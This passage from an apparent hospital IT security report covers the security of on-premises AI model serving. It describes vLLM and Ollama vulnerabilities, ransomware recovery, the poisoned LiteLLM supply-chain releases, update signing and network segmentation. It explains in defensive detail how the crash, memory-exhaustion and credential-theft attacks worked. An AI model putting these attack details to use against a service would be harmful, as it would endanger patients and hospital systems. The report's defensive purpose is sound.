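An attacker can stop the service faster by crashing it. One vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-54234, is in speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Tokens are numbered from 0, so the last valid number in a vocabulary of 128,000 is 127,999, but a certain sequence of requests could make vLLM choose 128,000. vLLM turned this into −1 and passed it back to the drafting step, where the lookup of a nonexistent token crashed the GPU process.

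All users share that process, so a crash loses everyone's unfinished answers and stops the service until it restarts. If loading the weights takes three minutes, an attacker who repeats the requests every three minutes can keep the service down all day. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* advises operators to accept these requests only from trusted clients or internal networks, which would not stop an attacker on a ward workstation. Checking each request for errors may not help either, because OSV's *CVE-2026-54234* (2026) says vLLM's front end treats the requests as valid. vLLM 0.24.0 fixed the flaw.

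A hospital that updated to vLLM 0.24.0 soon had to update again. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes CVE-2026-116177, which let attackers exhaust the server's memory without logging in. Because image files are compressed, a small file can unpack into a huge picture. A picture of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels takes 2.7 GB at three bytes per pixel. Image software normally limits the number of pixels to prevent this, but vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL models changed that limit for the whole program. Ferris traces such flaws to an early assumption that only trusted people would send requests, which many operators still make about their internal networks.

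Audio uploads have caused the same problem, which matters to a hospital that uses the server for dictation. vLLM limits audio uploads to 25 MB by default, but some versions read the whole file into memory before checking its size, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026). Even a 25 MB recording, which is within the limit, could expand to about 14.9 GB, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54233*.

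Other flaws let a logged-in user bypass an administrator's limits. In INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), a single request could contain any number of prompts, each of which vLLM treated as a separate job, so a quota on requests would not have restrained that user. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) describes functions that processed a user's data before applying the configured length limits. vLLM's developers fixed both in version 0.26.0, but the proxy should enforce its own limits on file size and on the number of prompts per request. It should also block functions that staff don't use. For example, anyone could exhaust LMDeploy's memory without logging in by using a function that prepares connections between servers, according to OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0 contains an unbounded resource allocation vulnerability* (2026).

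### Sharing out the capacity

On the server with four places, a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer prevents anyone from holding a place for more than about 40 seconds. The limit has to include the hidden tokens that some models produce while reasoning, since these take just as long. The limit can also cut an answer short, and a medication list that stops after six of nine drugs may look complete. The chat application therefore has to mark any answer that reached the limit.

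Quotas stop one user from taking all of the server's capacity. If the server runs four requests at once and each user can run only one, an attacker with a stolen account gets a quarter of the capacity, although four stolen accounts would still fill it. A daily quota should count tokens rather than requests, because one request may need sixty times as much computation as another. Researchers with thousands of letters to process can have a larger quota that applies only at night.

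A queue handles short peaks, but it needs a maximum length. If the server produces 12 answers a minute, a queue of 12 means a wait of about a minute. When the queue is full, the application should tell users that the service is busy, so that a doctor can write the letter herself. If users see only an empty screen, many will click again and add duplicate requests. The server should also cancel a request when the user closes the page, or it will finish an answer that nobody will read.

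The hospital can reserve two of the four places for clinical work, so that a flood of administrative requests can't delay the wards. This doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a clinician's session, or help if someone crashes the process, because all four places disappear together in a crash. A department that must have the model during a crash needs a second server process, preferably on another machine running a different version of the software.

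### How ransomware reaches the AI service

A ransomware attacker first needs a way into the network, such as a stolen VPN password, a vendor's maintenance link or an unpatched server. An AI gateway exposed to the internet could also provide one. Once inside, the attacker looks for credentials that give more access, and the AI service's configuration may contain passwords for the record system and other databases.

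With an administrator's account, the attacker can move to the staff directory, the backup system and the machines that host the hospital's virtual machines, unless segmentation prevents it. Many attackers copy data before encrypting it so they can threaten to publish it if the hospital refuses to pay for the key. Restoring from a backup does not remove this threat. A chat database is an attractive target because it is small and full of PHI.

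The attacker then encrypts as much as possible, as quickly as possible. Shared storage is an obvious target because many systems keep their files there. Virtual machine hosts are another, because a virtual machine's disk is normally one or a few files on its host. An attacker who controls a host can disable dozens of servers without logging in to any of them.

The chat application and proxy often run as virtual machines, and the model weights may be on shared storage. Even if the GPU server is a separate physical machine that the attacker never touches, staff can't use it without the proxy, the chat application and the directory that checks their passwords.

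Some of what the hospital loses is easy to replace.

| Item | Can the hospital recover it without a backup? | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Usually, by downloading them again | The hash, and an offline copy in case the publisher removes the file |
| Serving software | Usually, by downloading it again | A list of exact versions, and the installation files |
| Fine-tuned weights | Only by training again, if the training data survives | An encrypted backup, since the weights may reveal patient data |
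| Document index for retrieval | Only by rebuilding it from the original documents, if they survive | A backup, or a rebuilding procedure that someone has tested |
| System prompts, access rules and proxy settings | No, except from memory | A copy after every approved change |
| Chat history | No | Only what the retention rule allows |
| Audit logs | No | A copy on a separate machine |

The audit logs matter most in the first days, because investigators need them to work out which patients' data the attacker saw. Downloading public weights can also be difficult, because the hospital may have cut its internet connection.

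### How long hospitals have been offline

The University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC) discovered a ransomware attack on 19 February 2026. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported the next day that UMMC had closed all 35 of its clinics and taken every IT system offline as a precaution. Its emergency departments stayed open, and doctors wrote on paper. An AI server in UMMC's data centre would have gone down even if the attackers had never reached it.

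*Cyberattack Update* (Woodward, 2026) reports that internet access had returned by 27 February and that pharmacy and laboratory software was working. The electronic record system was due back the next day, nine days after the attack. That is three times as long as HHS's proposed rule would allow for restoring critical systems. But Woodward, who heads the medical center, wrote that outside experts considered it fast, since recovery typically takes weeks and sometimes months. The group Medusa claimed responsibility for the attack in March and threatened to publish stolen data. UMMC said in a statement to Mississippi Today, carried by News From The States, that the attack was not caused by a single user's error or a malicious email.

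A hospital can still be dealing with an attack long after its systems return. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports that a Tennessee hospital began notifying 337,917 people nine months after the intrusion. The research company Comparitech counted 134 confirmed ransomware attacks on US health care providers in 2025, according to the same article.

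Small hospitals had several outages in the autumn of 2026, though it isn't clear that ransomware caused them all. A ransomware group claimed responsibility for an attack in Missouri that disrupted records, imaging transfers and emergency routing, but the hospital had not confirmed it (DysruptionHub, 2026, *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital*). A Nebraska hospital had to replace its computers and its network (DysruptionHub, 2026, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*). In November, a California hospital took systems offline and its pharmacy reported delays (Topping, 2026, *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident*). A New Hampshire hospital diverted ambulances during an outage that was suspected, but not confirmed, to be caused by an attack (Topping, 2026, *Monadnock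 Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*).

### What the harm studies measured

The best evidence that ransomware kills patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026). They built a database of attacks on US hospitals and linked it to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They compared attacked hospitals with others attacked at least five weeks later. This comparison is sensible because hospitals that attackers choose may differ from those they leave alone.

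In the first week of a ransomware attack, the number of patients a hospital treated fell by 17–24%, then recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. Looking only at these patients avoids a serious bias, because attacked hospitals divert ambulances and so treat a different mix of patients afterwards. If 3 in 100 such patients would normally die, the increase would raise that to about 4. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in a systematic review, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, that the study attributes 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients to attacks between 2016 and 2021.

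An attack on one hospital can also disrupt care at its neighbours. Researchers at UC San Diego studied their own emergency department during a 2021 attack on a nearby hospital, which Michigan Public (2023) identifies as Scripps. More ambulances arrived, patients waited longer, and more left without treatment. Another study in the review looked at patients taken to hospitals near an attacked one after their hearts had stopped outside hospital. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. These percentages match 4 survivors out of 10 and 1 out of 22, so the drop may rest on very few patients.

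Straw and colleagues collected 316 kinds of harm, 132 from 59 published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. The posts cover failures that journals miss, such as those of door locks and ward alarms, but nobody can verify the posts. The collection also can't show how often each harm occurs. Rural patients may be at greater risk, because the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther from rural hospitals than from urban ones. Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and hospitals that serve poorer patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

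These studies show what can happen when a hospital suddenly loses software that its staff rely on, which is a reason to limit reliance on an AI model while it is still new. However, they concern the loss of records, laboratories, imaging and telephones, and don't show that losing an AI model harms patients.

### Local or cloud: which outage is worse?

A local model keeps working when the internet connection fails, and suppliers advertise this. According to Mynavi News, the Japanese company Incerto launched an on-premises service in October 2026 that runs on hardware disconnected from the internet, so staff can still use it from hospital computers when outside services are down.

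A cloud model runs outside the data centre that the attacker encrypts, but staff still need a clean device, an internet connection and a working login to use it.

| What fails | Local model | Cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| The internet connection | Works | Unavailable |
| The cloud provider | Works | Unavailable |
| The hospital's staff directory | Unavailable, unless it has emergency accounts | Unavailable, if staff log in through the directory |
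| Shared storage or virtual machine hosts | Probably unavailable | Works, if staff can reach it |
| The whole hospital network, switched off as a precaution | Unavailable | Unavailable, except on separate devices with a mobile connection |

Attacks in 2024 showed how much damage a supplier's outage can do. An attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims, left hospitals across the United States unable to submit claims or receive payment (McDill, 2025). Another, on the laboratory company Synnovis, forced the London hospitals it serves to cancel operations and transfusions. Attackers also hit the hospital group Ascension directly that year, which cut staff off from the group's own records for weeks.

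In a ransomware attack, the choice between a local and a cloud model probably makes less difference than the table suggests. Once the record system is down and staff are writing on paper, neither model can access any records. A doctor could type a patient's history into a cloud model on a tablet, but writing the letter directly might be quicker. The local model has a clear advantage in an internet outage, because the hospital's own records may still be available, but the hospital still needs a plan for losing the model.

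### Which tasks should never depend on the model

A hospital relies too heavily on the model if the staff on duty couldn't do a task without it in the time the patient has. The hospital should have a way to check allergies, calculate drug doses, match blood for transfusion, decide which emergency patient to see first and report critical laboratory results without the model. The model may help with some of these tasks, but staff should be able to proceed without waiting for it.

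Staff can easily manage without the service for most current uses. If the radiologist can't get a plain-language version of a CT report, she can explain the result to the patient or send the version the next day. A doctor can write a discharge letter from a printed template, and researchers can wait. The hospital should list the substitute for each use on paper, because the shared drive may be unavailable too.

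The substitutes take time. If the model saves ten doctors on a ward half an hour each per day, losing it adds five hours to their combined daily work, while everyone is also learning to work on paper. Planners can estimate such delays in advance. *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures* simulates the treatment of twelve trauma patients in a hospital with and without its medical imaging system, and compares how long treatment takes. A hospital could run a similar simulation for a department that uses its AI service heavily.

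Staff also need practice working without the service. In UMMC's *'This has pulled us together'* (2026), the director of nursing quality says that nobody had charted by hand for an extended period in nearly 15 years. Some nurses had never done it and had to learn from experienced colleagues. UMMC had downtime procedures, but its staff found that a long outage needed more preparation. A doctor who has only corrected the model's summaries may similarly struggle to write one quickly. Switching the service off for an afternoon every few months would reveal such gaps before an attack.

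### Backups that an attacker can't delete

An attacker with an administrator's account will try to delete the backups before encrypting anything. Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *University of Mississippi Medical Center Still Offline After Ransomware Attack*, recommends keeping a copy offline, in immutable storage, or both. An offline copy has no connection to the network. Immutable storage stays connected, but nobody, including an administrator, can change or delete a file in it before a set date. The hospital also needs an offline copy of the key that decrypts the backups, because it can't restore them if the only copy of the key is in a password manager on a server the attacker has encrypted.

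If an intruder spends three weeks in the network before encrypting it, every backup from those weeks may contain the intruder's changes, such as a hidden account or an altered system prompt. The hospital should keep backups going back several months, and reinstall the server from clean software instead of restoring its whole disk. It can then restore the weights, settings and document index separately, checking each one. It should also replace the passwords and keys in the old settings, because the attacker may have copied them.

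A hospital can't be sure a backup works until someone has restored it. A realistic test starts with an empty machine that has no connection to the hospital network or the internet. An engineer who did not build the original service installs it from the offline copies and written instructions, checks the weights against their recorded hash, and runs the clinical test questions that the model passed before. A real recovery will take longer than this test, partly because investigators may want to keep the original GPU server as evidence. A hospital with no spare GPU should decide beforehand whether a smaller model on another machine would be acceptable.

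The AI service should be among the last systems to be restored. It depends on the network, the directory and the record system, and engineers have more urgent work until those are running. Staff should therefore expect to be without the model for longer than they are without electronic records.

When the service comes back after nine days of paper notes, the record system contains nothing about those days until staff enter the notes. Until then, a model that summarises the record will leave out any drug that a doctor started during the outage, and the summary will look complete. The hospital should keep summaries switched off for each patient until staff have entered that patient's notes.

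## How can an isolated system be updated safely?

An inference server with no internet connection still needs updates from outside to fix flaws in its software. Any update may bring an attacker's code into the hospital, but a hospital that delays updates leaves known flaws unfixed. Both problems occurred in 2026. Attackers got malware into official releases of LiteLLM, the gateway program, and many Ollama users missed an important fix because nobody told them about it.

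### How a security scanner led to poisoned LiteLLM releases

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, a public registry where Python developers publish their packages. They used a publishing token (a stored credential) that they had stolen from the project's release system.

The theft began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, an attacker stole a credential from Trivy's developers in late February. The developers replaced their credentials, but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP changed 76 of the 77 version labels of the component that runs Trivy in automated builds so that they pointed to malicious code. The altered scanner stole passwords and keys, then ran its normal scan, so developers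 saw nothing unusual.

LiteLLM's developers used the scanner Trivy to check their own code. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, blame three decisions. The developers had not fixed the Trivy version, they ran every build step in one shared environment, and they kept long-lived publishing credentials there. As a result, the scanner could read the PyPI token, although it only needed to read the code.

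The first malicious version, 1.82.7, stole data when the gateway started. The attackers uploaded a second, 1.82.8, thirteen minutes after the first. It added a file that Python runs every time Python starts, even if nobody uses LiteLLM. The malware collected database passwords, cloud keys and Kubernetes tokens. On a hospital's server, these could include the password for the record system.

Reports disagree about how long the two malicious LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and Trend Micro about three hours. The best figure is the 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), because PyPI did the blocking. PyPI received its first malware report only after 1 hour 19 minutes, so the 40-minute figure is too low. An alert from NHS Digital puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, just under three hours after the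 first upload. A hospital checking its own machines should use the wider period in LiteLLM's notice, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version. One machine can account for many downloads, so there were fewer victims than downloads. The official LiteLLM container image was not affected because its developers had pinned its packages to exact versions.

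Users noticed the attack quickly because a bug in the malware started so many processes that machines crashed. Without the bug, the malware might have run for days. Despite the quick detection, researchers later linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

### An updater that accepted any program

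Ollama's Windows program downloads new versions in the background and installs them without asking the user. It is supposed to check each update's digital signature first to confirm who published it. On 29 April 2026, CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national cybersecurity team, disclosed that this check accepted every file (CVE-2026-42248).

A second flaw, CVE-2026-42249, let an attacker put a program in the Windows Startup folder, where it would run at every login until someone deleted it. Ollama built the update's file path from text in the server's reply without removing the characters that mean "go up one folder".

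To exploit Ollama's auto-updater, an attacker first had to control the reply it received. Hartmann (2026), in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, warns about hotel and conference Wi-Fi. But the researcher who found the flaws told Help Net Security that someone on the same network would also need a forged certificate to pose as Ollama's server (*Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*). The attacker could instead have broken into that server or changed a setting on the laptop. A doctor's laptop on public Wi-Fi was therefore probably safer than the warnings suggest, but a break-in at Ollama could have reached every Windows machine with automatic updates on.

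The security company Striga reported both flaws to Ollama on 27 January, and Ollama added a fix to its source code 104 days later, on 11 May. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, which reproduces Ollama's release notes, first lists the fix under version 0.23.3, as "harden update flows", with no CVE number. The app catalogue lazycat.cloud lists a test build of that version on 12 May. Hartmann found no finished release with the fix that day, so Windows users went without one for at least 13 days after the flaws became public.

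In the meantime, users could switch off automatic downloads, an option Ollama added in version 0.17.1. A hospital should do this on managed laptops anyway, so that staff run only versions it has tested. Automatic updates can also fail. According to the release notes for version 0.17.4, version 0.17.1 would not update itself to the new version, and its users had to download the program again.

### A fix that nobody announced

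Version 0.17.1 also fixed Bleeding Llama, the flaw that let anyone who could reach Ollama's API copy text from its memory. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* gives most of the dates below. The release date comes from both Indusface and Hartmann, and the last entry comes from MITRE's official record.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | A Cyera researcher reports the flaw to Ollama |
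| 24 or 25 February | Ollama releases the fix in version 0.17.1 |
| 26 February | The researcher warns Ollama that users need a security notice |
| 2 March | The researcher asks MITRE for a CVE number and gets no reply |
| 26 April | The researcher turns to Echo, another organisation that can assign CVE numbers |
| 28 April | Echo assigns the number |
| 4 May | The official record appears |

*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the release of Ollama 0.17.1 to 25 February and the CVE number to 28 April, 62 days later. The release notes list support for a new model design, better memory use and web search, but no security fix, which supports the main complaint. The dates are less certain, because Hartmann puts the release on 24 February and MITRE's record shows that Echo reserved the number on 30 April.

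For a hospital, the date the record was published matters more than either, because vulnerability scanners compare installed software with published records. The fix had therefore been available for 68 or 69 days before an ordinary scanner could have flagged the flaw. Ollama's source code is public, so an attacker could have found the flaw during those ten weeks by comparing 0.17.1 with the previous version.

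A hospital that moved to the newest tested version once a month, regardless of the release notes, would have fixed the flaw by late March, while one that updated only when it saw a security warning would have stayed exposed the whole time.

### Plans for same-day patching

Hospital leaders expect AI to leave them less time to patch. *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* (Becker's Hospital Review) collected their views while Anthropic was withholding its Claude Mythos model because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health said that health care was already seeing an unprecedented rise in zero-day flaws, which attackers find before a fix exists. Jefferson Health was setting expectations for same-day patching. Robert Eardley of University Hospitals in Cleveland expected nightly code changes, which would require fully automated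 testing.

These are intentions, and hospitals have reasons to update more slowly. Clinical systems have to stay available, and Becker's notes that record systems have long upgrade cycles.

LiteLLM's developers worry that AI agents can turn a published fix into a working attack before users install it. They plan to release fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry first and publish them later. This would help hospitals with access to the registry, but those that rely on the public version would wait longer.

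Same-day patching is sensible for a flaw that attackers are using, but not for every release, because a hospital that always installs the newest version immediately may be among the first to install malware.

### What hashes and signatures prove

As with model weights, a matching hash shows only that a file is identical to the one used to generate the hash, so it offers no protection if an attacker supplied both the file and the hash.

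A publisher digitally signs a file by signing its hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly that file, but the user still has to check whose key it was. According to Hartmann, Ollama's repaired updater accepts an installer only if the signer is Ollama Inc.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a file is harmless. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release system, in the company's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes the defences the developers had added since March: signed container images, permanent version labels, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish.

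The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) explains how the attacker got past these. In May, someone accidentally published the master key to one of the company's internal systems. The team noticed but never revoked it. In October, the attacker used it to obtain the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, then those of two engineers. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed its publishing rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

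The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times. The container tags "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to it, for longer. A hospital that pulled either tag during that time would have received malware with the developers' signature.

### Where did this file come from?

A provenance record, or attestation, is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. It can expose attacks that a signature misses.

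In March the attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that the code on GitHub was clean throughout, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. If LiteLLM had normally published attestations, a release without one would have looked suspicious. The project has since adopted PyPI's system for producing them.

In October, a build record named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", but the real project is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen. A person could easily overlook that, so software should compare the name with the expected one and reject any difference. This check would have blocked the malicious container image. It would not have helped if the attacker had put the malware in the real repository, which the owner's token might have allowed, because the record would then have been accurate.

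### Old versions with valid signatures

An attacker can also do harm with a genuine file. Ollama 0.17.0 is an official release, but installing it reintroduces the Bleeding Llama vulnerability. In a rollback attack, an attacker who controls the download can pass off an old version as new if the updater checks only the signature. In a freeze attack, the attacker hides new releases so the machine never receives the fix.

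The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for update systems, prevents both. The publisher signs a list of the current files with a version number and an expiry date. The updater stores the highest version number it has received and rejects any lower one, which stops a rollback. It also rejects expired lists, so an attacker can't repeat an old one for long. TUF spreads the signing over several keys and keeps the most powerful ones offline, so someone who steals an everyday key can't replace all the others. TUF would not stop an attack like the one in October if the release system could use every key needed to approve a new file.

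If the publisher's update list expires after a day and the hospital imports updates once a month, the isolated server will reject an otherwise valid list. The hospital can solve this by checking the publisher's list on a connected machine when it downloads the updates, then signing its own list with an expiry date that fits its schedule.

### Signatures for models

Signatures are common for software but newer for model files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a hash for every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The signature therefore covers the chat template and configuration as well as the weights, and verification fails if anyone changes one of them.

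NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, and IBM published signatures with its Granite 4.0 models later that year. Most well-known open-weight models had no signature at the end of 2025, so a hospital should check whether its chosen developer now provides one.

After testing a model, a hospital can sign the whole folder with its own key, without waiting for the developer to sign it. The signature shows that the hospital approved those exact files, and the hospital can set the server to load only folders with that signature.

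### A procedure for importing updates

The procedure below has an ordinary route and an emergency route. The times are suggestions, except for the three-day wait, which PyPI gives as an example in its advice.

| Step | Ordinary update | Urgent security fix |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the exact version into the internal registry | Monthly | At once |
| Wait | Three days after release | No wait |
| Check the signature and source, and scan the files | Always | Always |
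| Run it on an isolated machine | One day | Two hours |
| Repeat the clinical tests | Full set | Short set now, full set within days |
| Release it in stages | One server, then the rest after two days | One server, then the rest the same day |
| Keep the previous version | Always | Always, with a warning about the flaw |

An internal registry is a store on the hospital's own network that holds only approved versions of models, packages and container images. The inference server downloads only from the registry. Laptops that run Ollama should get their installers from it too.

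To pin a package properly, the hospital has to record its hash as well as its version number. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists both for every package, and warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions. The hash matters because a version's contents can change. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a new file to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a post by its engineer Seth Larson that Simon Willison quotes. Labels such as "latest" are less reliable than version numbers because publishers are expected to point them at new releases.

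Waiting three days before installing a new release would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI blocked within hours. This works only because other people install the new version first and notice problems, so it doesn't protect against malware that stays hidden for a week.

A reasonable rule is to treat a fix as urgent and use the emergency route if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or if anyone on the network can exploit it without logging in. Because people rush to install security fixes, attackers could describe a malicious release as one. The emergency route should therefore skip the waiting period but keep the checks, and an engineer should confirm the flaw in a second source, such as an alert from a national cybersecurity team.

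The Trivy theft showed that the scanner needs limits too. A hospital should run it on the isolated test machine, where there are no passwords to steal, and get new versions through the same registry.

The isolated test has to last long enough to catch malware that delays its activity. The malware inserted into LiteLLM in March stole credentials and installed a backdoor that waited five minutes before first contacting the attackers' server, then tried again every 50 minutes. Checking only that the program starts would not have revealed the backdoor, but logging attempted connections for two hours probably would have.

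### Testing the answers again

An update to the serving software can change a model's answers even if the weights stay the same. In November 2026, Ollama changed how part of its API handles temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in each answer. When an application didn't specify a temperature, that part of the API used to apply 1.0, but from version 0.40.14 it uses the value that the model's developer chose (Releasebot, *Ollama Release Notes*, 2026). A hospital whose chat application never set the temperature might get different answers after the update, and a security test would not reveal the change.

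Ollama released four versions between 3 and 21 November, so clinicians can't reread hundreds of answers for each one. Software can compare doses and yes-or-no answers with the expected ones, so that a clinician reads only the answers that changed. At 12 answers a minute, a set of 600 questions takes 50 minutes to run. Randomness will change some answers, so the hospital should run the questions twice on the old version to see how much variation is normal.

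New weights need a fuller review, since any answer might change. The hospital should repeat its backdoor tests and have clinicians read a sample of answers from each department.

### Going back after a bad update

A hospital should release an update to one server first, preferably one that researchers use, and watch it for errors before updating the servers that the wards use. If something goes wrong, engineers can return to the previous version within minutes, provided they kept the container image, the weights and the settings. They should also copy the chat database before the update, because the new version may change the database's structure so that the old version can't read it.

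Rolling back an update can reopen a flaw that the update fixed. If the flaw is serious but the update also makes the model's answers worse, the hospital has no good version to run. Switching the service off for a day may be safer, since staff can do most of its tasks without it.

Recovering from a malicious update takes more than removing it. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) advises replacing every credential the program could reach and rebuilding important systems from clean images. IT-Administrator also warns that checking for the malware with `pip` would have triggered it again, because version 1.107.0 ran its code whenever Python started.

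### Leaving the updates to a supplier

A small hospital may not have the staff for any of this. Incerto, a Japanese company whose on-premises service runs on disconnected hardware, includes updates in the contract. Mynavi News reports that the hospital brings in only updates and public information, such as government notices, from outside. Incerto examines each update, installs it by a procedure agreed with the hospital, and connects the maintenance line only when necessary.

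Before installation, Incerto also looks for other ways into the hospital, such as VPN equipment, other suppliers' maintenance lines and mobile routers, and finds out who maintains each one. The hospital, Incerto and the other suppliers then write down who updates what, and when. This would help prevent a common failure in which each party assumes another is responsible for a patch.

The report describes the company's plans but not its results. It also leaves the most important check with the supplier. If attackers broke into Incerto, they could send a malicious update that the company's own staff appeared to have approved. A hospital that buys such a service can still ask for the hash of each update in advance through a separate channel, test the updated system with its own clinical questions, and refuse any update that arrives outside the agreed schedule.

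### When the model is part of a medical device

A hospital can replace the model behind a letter-writing service whenever it likes, but not the model inside a regulated medical device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises such devices. For most AI devices, the manufacturer must make a new submission before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or any major change to the intended use. New weights for a tool that detects bleeding on CT scans could easily require a new submission.

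The manufacturer can avoid repeated submissions with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. A plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model on scans from new machines as long as the model still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed test set. Changing the tool to look for tumours as well would normally need a new submission.

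Security patches are usually simpler because the FDA does not generally require a new submission for a change that only strengthens security and has no other effect on the device, though the manufacturer has to document its reasoning. A new version of the serving software that also changes the model's answers would not qualify so easily.

The European Union has similar rules. If a device needed assessment by an outside body, its manufacturer generally needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning while in use does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented at the initial assessment.

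In either case the manufacturer makes the change, so the hospital's own emergency route doesn't apply. If an engineer patches the device without the manufacturer, its testing may no longer be valid, and installing different weights could make the hospital responsible for a new, unauthorised device. The purchase contract should therefore state how quickly the manufacturer will test and release urgent fixes.

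## What do network segmentation and default-deny egress stop?

Network segmentation and default-deny egress stop most attacks in which the server has to contact a machine outside the hospital, and they slow an intruder who tries to move between systems. They do little to prevent altered answers, snooping by administrators or GPU overload, because none of these requires a connection that the network rules block.

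Segmentation might, for example, let a ward workstation open the chat page but not contact the inference server directly. With default-deny egress, the firewall drops every outgoing connection that no rule permits, including connections to an attacker's address that nobody has reported yet. A blocklist would let those through because it stops only known threats. CISA (2024) found a related weakness in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) at a US federal organisation, whose defenders looked for known-bad activity and so had trouble noticing other techniques. CISA advised recording what normal traffic looks like and permitting only that.

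### Three zones on one server

The University Hospital Bonn system combines the two controls. Nowak and colleagues run it on one machine with eight GPUs. The proxy, the chat application, vLLM and the monitoring software run in containers, which Docker connects through separate virtual networks that form three zones.

The entry zone contains the reverse proxy and accepts connections only from the hospital's network. The chat application and vLLM run on an internal network behind it. This internal network has no gateway (the router a machine needs to reach other networks), so a program in vLLM's container has no route to the internet. The hospital adds the exit zone only if the service needs another system, such as the staff directory that checks logins. A small proxy in that zone, which the researchers call an airlock, can contact only the private addresses listed in its settings.

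The server's operating system adds a second barrier, a firewall that checks traffic containers send to other networks. Malware that controls only a container can't change the firewall's rules because they are outside the container. The rules cover both IPv4 and IPv6, the older and newer systems of internet addresses, because blocking only IPv4 may let the same traffic leave over IPv6.

A monitoring program also checks whether a forbidden connection has become possible, and stops the containers if it has. An outage is better than a possible leak if staff can manage without the service, but a network engineer's mistake could also trigger this kill switch in the middle of a shift.

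The design's main weakness is that all three zones are on the same machine. An attacker who escaped from a container and gained root on the server could delete the firewall rules and switch off the monitoring. A hospital can guard against this by repeating the rules for outgoing traffic on a separate firewall that the server's administrators don't control.

### A short rule set

A hospital with a similar design could start with eight rules:

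1. Ward workstations may open encrypted connections to the entry proxy, on one port.
2. The entry proxy may contact the chat application.
3. The chat application may contact the inference server and the directory proxy.
4. The directory proxy may contact one directory server, at one address and port.
5. The server's operating system may send log entries to one log machine.
6. The server's operating system may download approved files from the internal registry during an update.
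7. One administration machine may log in to the server.
8. The firewall drops and records everything else, in both directions and for both kinds of address.

No rule lets the inference software itself start a connection. It only answers requests, so any attempt to contact another machine is a sign of a fault or an attack. Rule 8 records the attempt, and that record should trigger an alarm.

The rules name destinations inside the hospital only. Adding a public website for convenience, such as a model registry, would weaken them considerably.

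### What Bonn planned for and tested

Nowak and colleagues list five threats with the main controls against each.

| Threat | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Model files run hostile code that tries to send data out | Internal network, host firewall |
| A software package or container image contains malware | Host firewall, isolation monitoring |
| An attacker sends data out through the directory link | Dedicated proxy, fixed addresses, certificate checks |
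| An attacker runs commands in the chat application | Hardened proxy, fewer container privileges, host firewall |
| An attacker recovers keys or passwords from storage | Keys held in memory, read-only folders, few writable folders |

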